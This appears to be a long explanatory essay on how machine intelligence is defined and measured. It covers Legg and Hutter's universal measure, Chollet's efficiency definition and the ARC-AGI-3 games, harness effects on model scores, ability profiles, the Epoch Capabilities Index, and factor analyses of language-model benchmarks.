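The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a language has a built-in command for shelves, it can describe a stockroom in very few symbols. Suppose a second reference machine needs 5 bits for the coin game, 3 for the maze and only 2 for the stockroom. The agents earn the same rewards as before:

| Environment | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
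|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Stockroom | 1/32 | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

On the second machine, A scores 0.2/32 + 0.2/8 + 1.0/4 ≈ 0.281, and B scores 0.6/32 + 0.5/8 + 0.1/4 ≈ 0.106. A is now far ahead, although neither agent has changed.

Any reference machine can run another machine's programs if it has a translator, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. But a translator of *c* bits can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^c. In the example, 3 bits changed the stockroom's weight by a factor of 8, which was enough to reverse the ranking. A translator of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, would allow a factor of about 10³⁰.

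Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could affect how agents compare. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later proved that this is not guaranteed in general, even for AIXI.

One of their proofs starts with the first action of the AIXI that is perfect on your preferred reference machine. In an invented environment, that action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight. On that machine, that AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

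Leike and Hutter also proved the reverse. For any behaviour that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. In the case of doing nothing, the machine puts most of the weight on an environment that gives normal rewards until the agent does something, and zero reward forever after. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", whereas the 2007 paper had listed objectivity among the measure's advantages.

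Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, and the problem might disappear if we could restrict the choice to natural ones. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt looked for the machines that others could imitate most easily, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but somebody still has to choose the standard.

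The experiments with AIQ are a little more encouraging. Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the tape and swapped the order of the reward and the observation, and got much the same results. But these were small changes to one machine, and BF was the only language they tried.

### No free lunch

If the number of problems is finite, we could avoid choosing weights by counting every problem equally, but then no system would score higher than any other. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if an algorithm does especially well on one class of problems, its results on other problems offset the advantage. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, they put it more simply, saying that any two algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

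For example, suppose a building has three valves, each either leaking or dry, so there are eight possible patterns. A robot has time to inspect two valves and scores a point for each leak it finds. Robots C and D both start with valve 1. C then goes to valve 2 if valve 1 is leaking and to valve 3 if it is dry, while D does the opposite.

| | Robot C's average | Robot D's average |
|---|---|---|
| Four patterns where valves 1 and 2 are in the same state | 1.25 | 0.75 |
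| Four patterns where valves 1 and 2 are in different states | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| All eight patterns | 1 | 1 |

A robot that picked two valves at random would also average 1. When all eight patterns are equally likely, the state of valve 1 gives no information about the other two, so no strategy can use it.

In a real building, however, valves 1 and 2 might be on the same old pipe, so that they are in the same state 80% of the time. C then averages 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 1.15, and D averages 0.85. In an abstract collected on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, Droste, Jansen and Wegener (1998) argued that the theorem's scenario doesn't model real-life optimisation and that techniques differ in efficiency in more realistic scenarios.

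Legg and Hutter reply similarly that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments uniformly. This is correct, but it doesn't show that their weights are right. The building's maintenance records can show how often valves 1 and 2 leak together. Nobody has comparable records for all computable environments, so the weights rest on Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Even if simple patterns are more likely, the coin game and the stockroom show that which patterns count as simple can depend on the machine.

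### Whether the measure avoids goals

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, Υ, is a weighted sum of a system's scores across all the environments they consider. Each environment is a task because it includes a rule for giving reward, and Legg and Hutter themselves say that the environment implicitly defines the goal. The measure therefore depends on goals, even though they never specify a job.

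So the measure is close to task utility averaged over a distribution of tasks. Unlike task utility, it doesn't subtract the cost of running the system, and its rewards don't express what any particular party values. But somebody still chose the distribution, by choosing the reference machine and the rule that turns program lengths into weights.

The measure also assumes that the agent takes its goals from the reward. The thermostat from the NIST workshop would hold a room at 21 °C whether it was rewarded or penalised for doing so. AIQ reverses the rewards half the time, so the thermostat's gains and losses would cancel out and it would score zero, the same as random action. A chess program that always tried to win would also score zero. AIQ tests whether a system can find out which actions are rewarded and then take them. That is useful to know about a system that will receive new goals every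 day, but we learn almost nothing from it about a device with one permanent job.

Most practical jobs barely affect the score. A program that simulated a hospital well enough to test a delivery robot would need more than 1,000 bits (about 125 typed characters), so its weight would be less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. Even perfect deliveries would add almost nothing to the robot's score. A high score could still indicate that a robot would work well in a hospital if the skills that earn reward in very simple environments carry over to hospital corridors, but someone would have to show that they do.

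A defender of the measure can accept all this and reply that some distributions are less arbitrary than others. A developer who chooses a single task can pick one the product already does well. It's much harder to build a system that excels at a random sample of all computable tasks without making it good at learning. The rule for the weights is also short, and Legg and Hutter fixed it without any particular product in mind. An intelligence test for people reflects its designers' culture when it gives more weight to words than to shapes, and a rule based on program length at least avoids that bias.

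I think this is a good defence of the measure for comparing learning algorithms whose future uses are unknown, because a broad distribution is then a reasonable hedge and any narrow one would be a guess. The defence is weaker for somebody who knows the job. Delivering medicines is an arbitrary goal from the point of view of computer science, but it is exactly what the hospital needs the robot to do. A single total also doesn't show how evenly a system's success is spread. On the second machine, for example, A gets nearly 90% of its score from the stockroom.

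The choice of reference machine can also make a general measure resemble a task score. Legg and Veness point out that a reference machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour environments that lists can describe compactly. With a machine that closely resembled the real world, the test would become a simulation of reality in which each challenge was as likely as it is in life. A more specialised reference machine could mostly produce hospital corridors, doorways and beds. If its rewards reflected what the hospital wanted, the "intelligence" score would estimate how useful the robot would be there.

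### Adapting with limited knowledge and resources

Pei Wang defines intelligence differently. Legg and Hutter quote him as describing it as the ability of an information-processing agent "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such an agent has limited memory and processing power, has to respond before it can consider everything, and may face problems nobody prepared it for.

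The two definitions differ most sharply on AIXI, which has the highest possible universal intelligence but needs unlimited computing power to work out its actions. By Wang's definition, AIXI isn't intelligent at all, because it never has to manage with too few resources.

Legg and Hutter answer that including a limit on resources in the definition is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

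The rat example is a good objection to ranking systems by ability per gram of brain, but Wang's definition doesn't require such a ranking. It specifies the conditions under which adapting counts as intelligence, and both the rat and the human meet them. The argument that mentioning limits is superfluous because all real systems have them overlooks differences in how systems respond to those limits. A definition that ignores limits can't distinguish a system that manages them well from one that avoids them by brute force.

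A look-up table is the extreme case. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could do well on a universal intelligence test by memorising what AIXI would do for enough of the early steps, because later rewards count for very little in their version of the test. The table would be enormous, but Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent works by a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds. It does matter on Wang's definition, because a table of stored answers doesn't adapt.

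Suppose two delivery robots earn the same reward over a week in a hospital. One came with complete building plans and a connection to a data centre. The other had no map and only a small onboard processor, and had to adapt much more. The hospital got the same deliveries from both, so it might not care about the difference unless the building changed and nobody updated the plans, or the connection failed. It would also care how much the data centre costs.

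Wang's definition doesn't include a formula, so an evaluator can't use it alone to calculate how much more intelligent the second robot is. The evaluator would have to decide how to measure what each system knew at the start and how much computing it used. François Chollet's measure of learning efficiency has the same problem. Judging whether a system has adapted also requires a standard, even though Wang refers only to the system's own environment and not to every possible one. For example, the hospital would judge that its robot adapted badly when it came to prefer quiet corridors, even though the robot did well by its own standard.

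## Intelligence as a profile of abilities or as efficiency in learning

Pei Wang's definition doesn't specify how to measure what a system knew when it started. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, defined intelligence in terms of this prior knowledge and the experience the system needs to learn a task. He argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task through built-in knowledge or training data.

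### How developers buy skill

Skill and the ability to acquire it usually go together in people, because people have to learn skills such as chess. Deep Blue had the skill without the ability to acquire it, because its engineers worked out how a machine could play chess and wrote that method as a program. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper of a mathematical proof, which record someone's intelligence but are not themselves intelligent.

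Training data can replace the engineers' knowledge. A program could store a good action for every situation in its records and, in a new situation, copy the action from the most similar one. With enough records it could play any video game well, but it would cope no better than before with a situation unlike any it had recorded. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI trained its program Five on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, and Five beat top human players. But it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

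Chollet accepts task scores when a system only needs to do the task as first specified, as with the thermostat. He thinks they mislead when a system has to handle situations its developer didn't plan for. In those cases he wants evidence of *developer-aware generalisation*, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. New levels of CoinRun don't qualify, because the developer has the program that generates them and can produce any number of practice levels.

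### Skill gained per unit of information

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, what it experienced and how far it had to generalise. In simplified symbols,

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × G / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value of solving it. P is *priors*, the share of the solution that the system already contains when it starts. E is *experience*, the relevant new information it receives while learning, relative to the size of the solution. G is the *generalisation difficulty*, the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge and the simplest behaviour that works in training. The full formula also allows for failure, so a system that learns a task only half the time gets half the credit.

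Suppose two robots learn to deliver medicines equally well, so they would get the same mark on a test of their deliveries. For both, ω and θ are 1, G is 0.6 and P is 0.1. One robot learns each thing the first time and needs experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The other has to meet most things more than once to learn them, so its experience adds up to 1.1 and it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5.

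One of Chollet's examples shows why generalisation is difficult. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but the next point, −0.1, is also "true", so the rule misclassifies it. A learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right, although its program is longer. Occam's razor, on which Legg and Hutter based their weights, seems to favour the short rule. Chollet replies that the shortest program for past situations may discard information that later ones require.

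P, E and G all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's K does, so nobody can calculate them exactly. In practice, Chollet's formula serves as advice that testers should compare systems with similar starting knowledge, state what that knowledge is, and use tasks that nobody could practise for.

Goals enter the score through the values ω, which Chollet calls subjective, and a task that nobody values drops out. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single absolute scale because even human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points, but they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest. He therefore limits the range to tasks that matter to humans, which is sensible for anyone who wants human-like AI but is still a choice of goals.

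*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that efficiency in acquiring skills covers everything we mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet himself doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. A more practical problem is that his formula penalises preparation. A delivery robot that knew the whole hospital on arrival and made no mistakes on its first day would serve the hospital well, but its G and its score would both be close to zero.

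### The ARC-AGI-3 games

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and the matching output, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

Training on large numbers of similar puzzles apparently does help. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the later versions of the test. When it checked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes this as a strong sign that the model had learned from ARC data. Developers could train models for the test, whether or not they meant to, even though it was designed to stop them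 from gaining skill simply by using more training data.

In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on ideas that the designers think people understand from infancy, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. The screen changes only when the player acts, so fast reflexes are no advantage. The 25 public games are for demonstration, and the official scores come from private games, which are harder and deliberately different.

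Testers count the player's actions. Ten members of the public try each game, and the human baseline for a level, *h*, is the median number of actions among those who complete it. A system that takes *a* actions scores (h/a)² for the level. With a baseline of 10, a system scores 100% if it takes 10 actions, 25% if it takes 20, and 4% if it takes 50. Testers stop a run at five times the baseline. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has 1/15 of the weight and the last has 5/15. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns a small bonus, up to a limit.

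These rules reflect judgments about what matters. Suppose one agent finishes every game but always uses twice as many actions as people do. It scores 25%. In every game, another agent completes the first three of five levels in as many actions as people use, then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. Without the squaring, the first agent would score 50% and rank above the second. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks a linear score gives too much credit to inefficient play. That is reasonable for a test of learning, but someone who needed the games finished would prefer the first agent.

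When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means only that at least two of the ten testers completely solved each game it accepted. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in the summer. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day.

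The difference came from how much earlier information the software around the model retained. OpenAI had found the problem in July while investigating Sol's low score. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning retained and with *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of the previous amount.

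ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize also varied how much effort the model put into reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
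|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with its memory intact and no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level.

ARC Prize had good reasons to be suspicious of harnesses. Before the release, it had tested one from Duke University, which raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The Duke researchers had designed their harness with a few of the public games in mind, so the higher score partly measured their ingenuity. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, relies on general features that any OpenAI customer can switch on, and it contains no strategies for the games.

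TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. This is a fair warning against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW admits it had done itself. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. But even the 62.7% depends on software, because no model can play without something that shows it the grid and carries out its moves, and the Standard harness also determines what the model can remember. The Standard score is the better one for a buyer comparing models from several companies under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get from Astra with those features on.

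ARC Prize infers from the action counts that Astra learns efficiently. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In Chollet's terms, counting actions is a rough way to measure E. It doesn't measure P, which includes everything Astra learned in training, and it doesn't count computation between moves. ARC Prize reports the cost separately. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the set's 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

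Efficient play also doesn't establish how a player reasoned. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts action counts as useful evidence about behaviour but argues that they shouldn't define good reasoning. A model and a person may make similar moves without forming the same ideas or revising the same guesses. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it doesn't claim that Astra has it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

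*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a later article from December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra closed the remaining gap, scoring 100% with a provider adapter. It also reports that the company Tufa Labs won the foundation's open ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using software that anyone can run offline. Tufa Labs had won a small preview competition in 2025 with 12.58%. By Chollet's argument, some of the credit for such an entry belongs to the people who built it for these games.

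### Ten abilities from human psychology

A system can learn new games quickly but be unable to hear or to remember its user the next day. An *ability profile* shows such differences by scoring several abilities separately.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar for AGI at a well-educated adult: the system must have at least as wide a range of mental abilities as such a person, and be at least as good at using them. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of how human mental abilities are organised. Psychologists arrived at it by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rose and fell together. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each of them 10% of the total, and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

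| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

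The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. GPT-5 has 19 of the 20 available points for a job that needs only knowledge, reading and writing, but its zero for storing memories could rule it out as a personal assistant that has to remember what its user said months ago. The equal weights depend on goals, because they treat mathematics and hearing as equally valuable tenths of general intelligence, and no fact about GPT-5 could show that this is right.

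*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fares Fourati, 2025) criticised the way the total is calculated. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, but perfect mathematics doesn't help a system that can't remember its instructions. If you multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root instead, a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati combined averages of varying strictness, and GPT-5's score fell from 57% to about 24%. His method is better if the abilities depend on each other in every job, but too harsh if many jobs don't need all of them.

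A deeper problem is inferring abilities from test scores. The testers observe only answers, and the statistics behind the ten abilities come from people, so a machine's strengths may group differently. Six years before the ten-ability score, Chollet advised AI researchers not to use the human list as a strict template, partly because psychologists still argue about it. He also wanted to leave out abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing, because a developer can produce them in a machine by supplying more data. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics make up 30% of the maximum score in *A Definition of AGI* and just over half of GPT-5's total.

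Hendrycks and colleagues do watch for one kind of performance that hides a missing ability, which they call a capability contortion. A model that can't store memories may seem to have them if its developer lets it reread a very long conversation each time it answers. ARC Prize's two harnesses raise the same issue. Summaries and saved reasoning helped Astra use what it had learned earlier in a game, but they came from the system around the model. A researcher studying how minds work would want to score the memory aid separately, while a user mostly wants the assistant to remember.

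*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a different list of ten abilities. Eight are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. DeepMind proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults, then showing where each system falls in the human range for each ability.

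A result such as "better than 70% of adults at planning" is easier to interpret than a percentage of a fixed maximum, and the profile keeps the abilities separate instead of weighting and combining them. But the scores still depend on which tests represent each ability, and they don't show whether a system is good enough for a particular job. A system that is better than 70% of adults at attention may be good enough to sort post but far from good enough to control air traffic.

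The two lists also differ more than one would expect if there were a single correct set. DeepMind's taxonomy includes social cognition and metacognition, which *A Definition of AGI* doesn't count as separate abilities. Mathematics and speed each make up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI* but aren't separate faculties in DeepMind's taxonomy.

### One number from many benchmarks

Some evaluators instead combine all the results into one number. This is difficult because no model has been tested on everything, and some tests are harder than others. A model that scores 50% on research mathematics may be more capable than one that scores 90% on school arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, addresses both problems in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Anson Ho and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It is similar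 to the one exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers.

Each model has an unknown ability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* controls how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and *a* that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once.

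Suppose there are two models and two benchmarks, each with *a* equal to 1. Model M scores 50% on benchmark X and 12% on benchmark Y. Model N scores 88% on X and 50% on Y. If we set M's ability to 0, its 50% on X means that X's difficulty is also 0. N's 88% on X then puts its ability at 2, and N's 50% on Y puts Y's difficulty at 2. We can check these values against M's score on Y. An ability of 0 and a difficulty of 2 give a predicted score of 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, which matches M's actual score. The same calculation would have predicted this score if M had never taken Y.

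Only differences between values on this scale are meaningful, because adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the expected scores the same. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. An index of 150 doesn't mean that a model is 15% more capable than one with an index of 130.

Here the observed quantities are benchmark scores, and ability is a *latent variable*, which analysts can't observe directly and must estimate from the scores. The estimate assumes that a single ability is enough to explain the scores. Suppose a third model scores 50% on both X and Y. Its ability is 0 judging by X and 2 judging by Y. With the difficulties of X and Y fixed, the best compromise is 1, which implies scores of 73% on X and 27% on Y, each wrong by 23 points. The model is unusually good at whatever Y requires and unusually bad at what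 X requires, but this can't be seen from the index. How often this happens depends on whether the abilities of AI models are correlated.

The index reflects only the benchmarks that people chose to build and Epoch chose to include, so their goals can influence it even though nobody assigns a value to each task in the calculation. If researchers write ten coding tests for every test of spoken conversation, a model that codes well will rank as more capable than one that talks well.

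Different choices can make the same model look very different. According to TNW, Astra first scored 61 on the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. That was the same score as the model it replaced, despite the jump on ARC-AGI-3. The firm released a new version of the index with harder tasks the next day.

### Complexity in a system's design

All the measures so far start from behaviour. John Horst, an engineer at NIST, wanted to measure intelligence from a system's design, so that engineers could compare two designs before building either. *A Native Intelligence Metric for Artificial Systems* (Horst, 2002) defines native intelligence as the *specified complexity* in a system's information content. A design is complex if it is very unlikely to arise by chance, and specified if it matches a pattern people already knew independently of it, which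 for a machine mostly means that it does something useful.

The following year, Horst's *Exercising a Native Intelligence Metric on an Autonomous On-Road Driving System* worked out an example. A car comes up behind a slower object in its lane. It can pass on the left, pass on the right, run over the object, straddle it, slow down and follow, or stop on the shoulder. At least one of these six manoeuvres is acceptable in each situation, so there are 63 possible sets of acceptable manoeuvres. Horst compares the car with a driver who chooses by rolling a die. If three manoeuvres are acceptable, the die picks one of them half the time, and a car that always chooses an acceptable manoeuvre scores −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. If only one is acceptable, it scores −log₂(1/6), or about 2.6 bits.

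A subsystem that can perform all six manoeuvres, and always chooses an acceptable one, scores 69.637 bits over the 63 combinations. A simpler subsystem can't recognise objects, so it never runs over anything, even a paper bag. Horst leaves out every combination in which running over the object would have been acceptable and gives this subsystem 41.962 bits.

He concedes that the gap may look too large, and most of it comes from his decision to leave out 32 combinations. In 31 of them, the simpler subsystem had another acceptable manoeuvre. If it gets credit for those, it loses only the case where running over the object is the only acceptable choice. Its score then rises to about 67.05 bits, and the gap shrinks from almost 28 bits to less than 3.

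Horst's measure counts only the part of a design that produces correct manoeuvres, because complexity without success is no merit. A million lines of code that never run would make a program more complex but no better at driving. The standard of correct driving has to exist independently of the car, for example in drivers' manuals. The full metric has a second number for how complex it is to generate the useful behaviour, but Horst calculates only the bits in this example.

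That meets the objection, but it makes the metric depend on success. Engineers can't calculate the bits until they know which manoeuvres are acceptable and are sure that the design will carry them out. The result is a count of successes that gives more weight to those a die would rarely produce, much like Yudkowsky's bits of optimisation. The goal comes from the rules of the road, and the metric ignores how serious a failure would be. Every combination counts once, however common it is, and swerving around a paper bag scores the same as swerving around a child if the same number of manoeuvres are acceptable in each case.

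The method also requires a design that engineers can analyse. Horst chose finite state machines, which list every state a controller can be in and what moves it from one to the next. A neural network with billions of learned numbers has no such list, so engineers would have to test it with the paper bag to find out which manoeuvres it would choose.

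## Whether a general score predicts success at a particular job

A general score helps a hospital choose a delivery robot if robots with higher scores also tend to deliver medicines better. The *predictive validity* of a score is how well it predicts later success at a particular job. Researchers usually express it as a *correlation*, a number from −1 to 1. At 1, the two sets of results lie on a rising straight line, so you can calculate one exactly from the other. The same is true at −1, except that the line falls. At 0, fitting a straight line to the results doesn't help you estimate one from the other.

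The 2000 NIST workshop had no such numbers for machines. Researchers now have scores for hundreds of language models on dozens of tests, but far fewer results from actual jobs, so most of the evidence is about whether one test score predicts another.

### Spearman's single factor and Thomson's reply

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that performance on every test depends partly on a single general ability, *g*, and partly on something specific to that test. *Factor analysis*, the method that grew out of his work, is used to find a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce the correlations between tests.

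Three tests might have correlations with *g*, called *loadings*, of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If *g* is all they share, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, so the three correlations are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. An analyst starts with the correlations and calculates the loadings from them. The average of the squared loadings is the share of the differences in scores (the *variance*) that *g* accounts for, here 57%.

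This pattern doesn't prove that a single ability exists. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson produced correlations very much like Spearman's without using a general factor. He later developed this into a theory that the mind has many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

If there are 100 elements, a test that draws on a fraction of 0.5 uses 50 of them, and a test that draws on 0.32 uses 32. On average, half of those 32 will also be among the 50, so the tests share 16. If every element contributes equally to a score, the correlation between the two tests is

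16 / √(50 × 32) = 16 / 40 = 0.4

or, in terms of the fractions, √(0.5 × 0.32). A follower of Spearman would explain the same 0.4 by loadings of about 0.71 and 0.57 on *g*.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sides with Spearman. He argues that elements capable of helping with any test are already a general ability, divided into parts, and that Thomson's fractions are loadings under another name. He also objects that Thomson never explained how a mind would divide a problem among the elements and combine their answers. That objection is fair if the theory is meant to describe how minds work. He partly concedes Thomson's point in his first argument, because he accepts that one ability and a thousand parts would produce the same correlations. *Measuring mental capacity* fitted a modern version of Thomson's model to test scores and likewise found the two models statistically indistinguishable,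 although they imply very different things about the brain.

Somebody who only wants a forecast can mostly ignore this dispute. If two tests correlate at 0.4, a high score on one is modest evidence of a high score on the other, whichever theory is true. But the theories have different implications for what happens when someone trains for a test. If both tests depend on a single ability and the training raises it, both scores improve. In Thomson's example, 34 of the elements in the first test play no part in the second. Training those 34 would raise the first score and leave the second unchanged, so anyone who relied on the old correlation would overestimate the second score. This is a serious problem for a general score of AI, because developers know which tests attract attention and can train for them.

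### Factor studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks, treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. It found three factors. Comprehension explained 33% of the variance, predicting the next words of ordinary text 31%, and reasoning 17%. Models given extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. A single combined score could therefore stay the same while a model became better for one job and worse for another.

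A sample of 29 is very small for this method, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method, which works better with small samples, and found broadly similar groups of tasks.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. The 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. They also expected four narrower abilities but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading. They avoided calling the general factor intelligence. None of the tests involved spatial problems, and the scores might reflect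 what the models had absorbed in training rather than an ability to deal with new problems.

Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while Ilić and Gignac found a single dominant one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this difference partly to tests that cover too narrow a range, since factor analysis can't find an ability that no test measures. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were built from parts of the same benchmark, MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions about school and professional subjects. None of their tests directly measured next-word prediction, whereas Burnell and colleagues included several that did.

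Newer studies also find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 popular benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a defect of the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) finds that the largest component explains about half the variance in the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies used different statistical methods and numbers of tests.

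Epoch's analysis also found a second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models score high on it if, for their general level, they are unusually good at tasks such as office work and operating a computer, and unusually bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest. This component matters to a company that wants software to process its invoices, even though it explains much less of the variance than the first.

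### Release dates, model size and training data

A general factor can look stronger than it is because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. For example, two old models might score 20 and 30 on a coding test, and 30 and 20 on a writing test, while two new models score 80 and 90 on coding, and 90 and 80 on writing. Across all four models, the correlation between coding and writing is 0.95. Within each generation it is −1, because the better coder is the worse writer, so the 0.95 would mislead someone choosing between the two new models.

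Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between its benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years will tend to agree more closely than those that cover only recent models.

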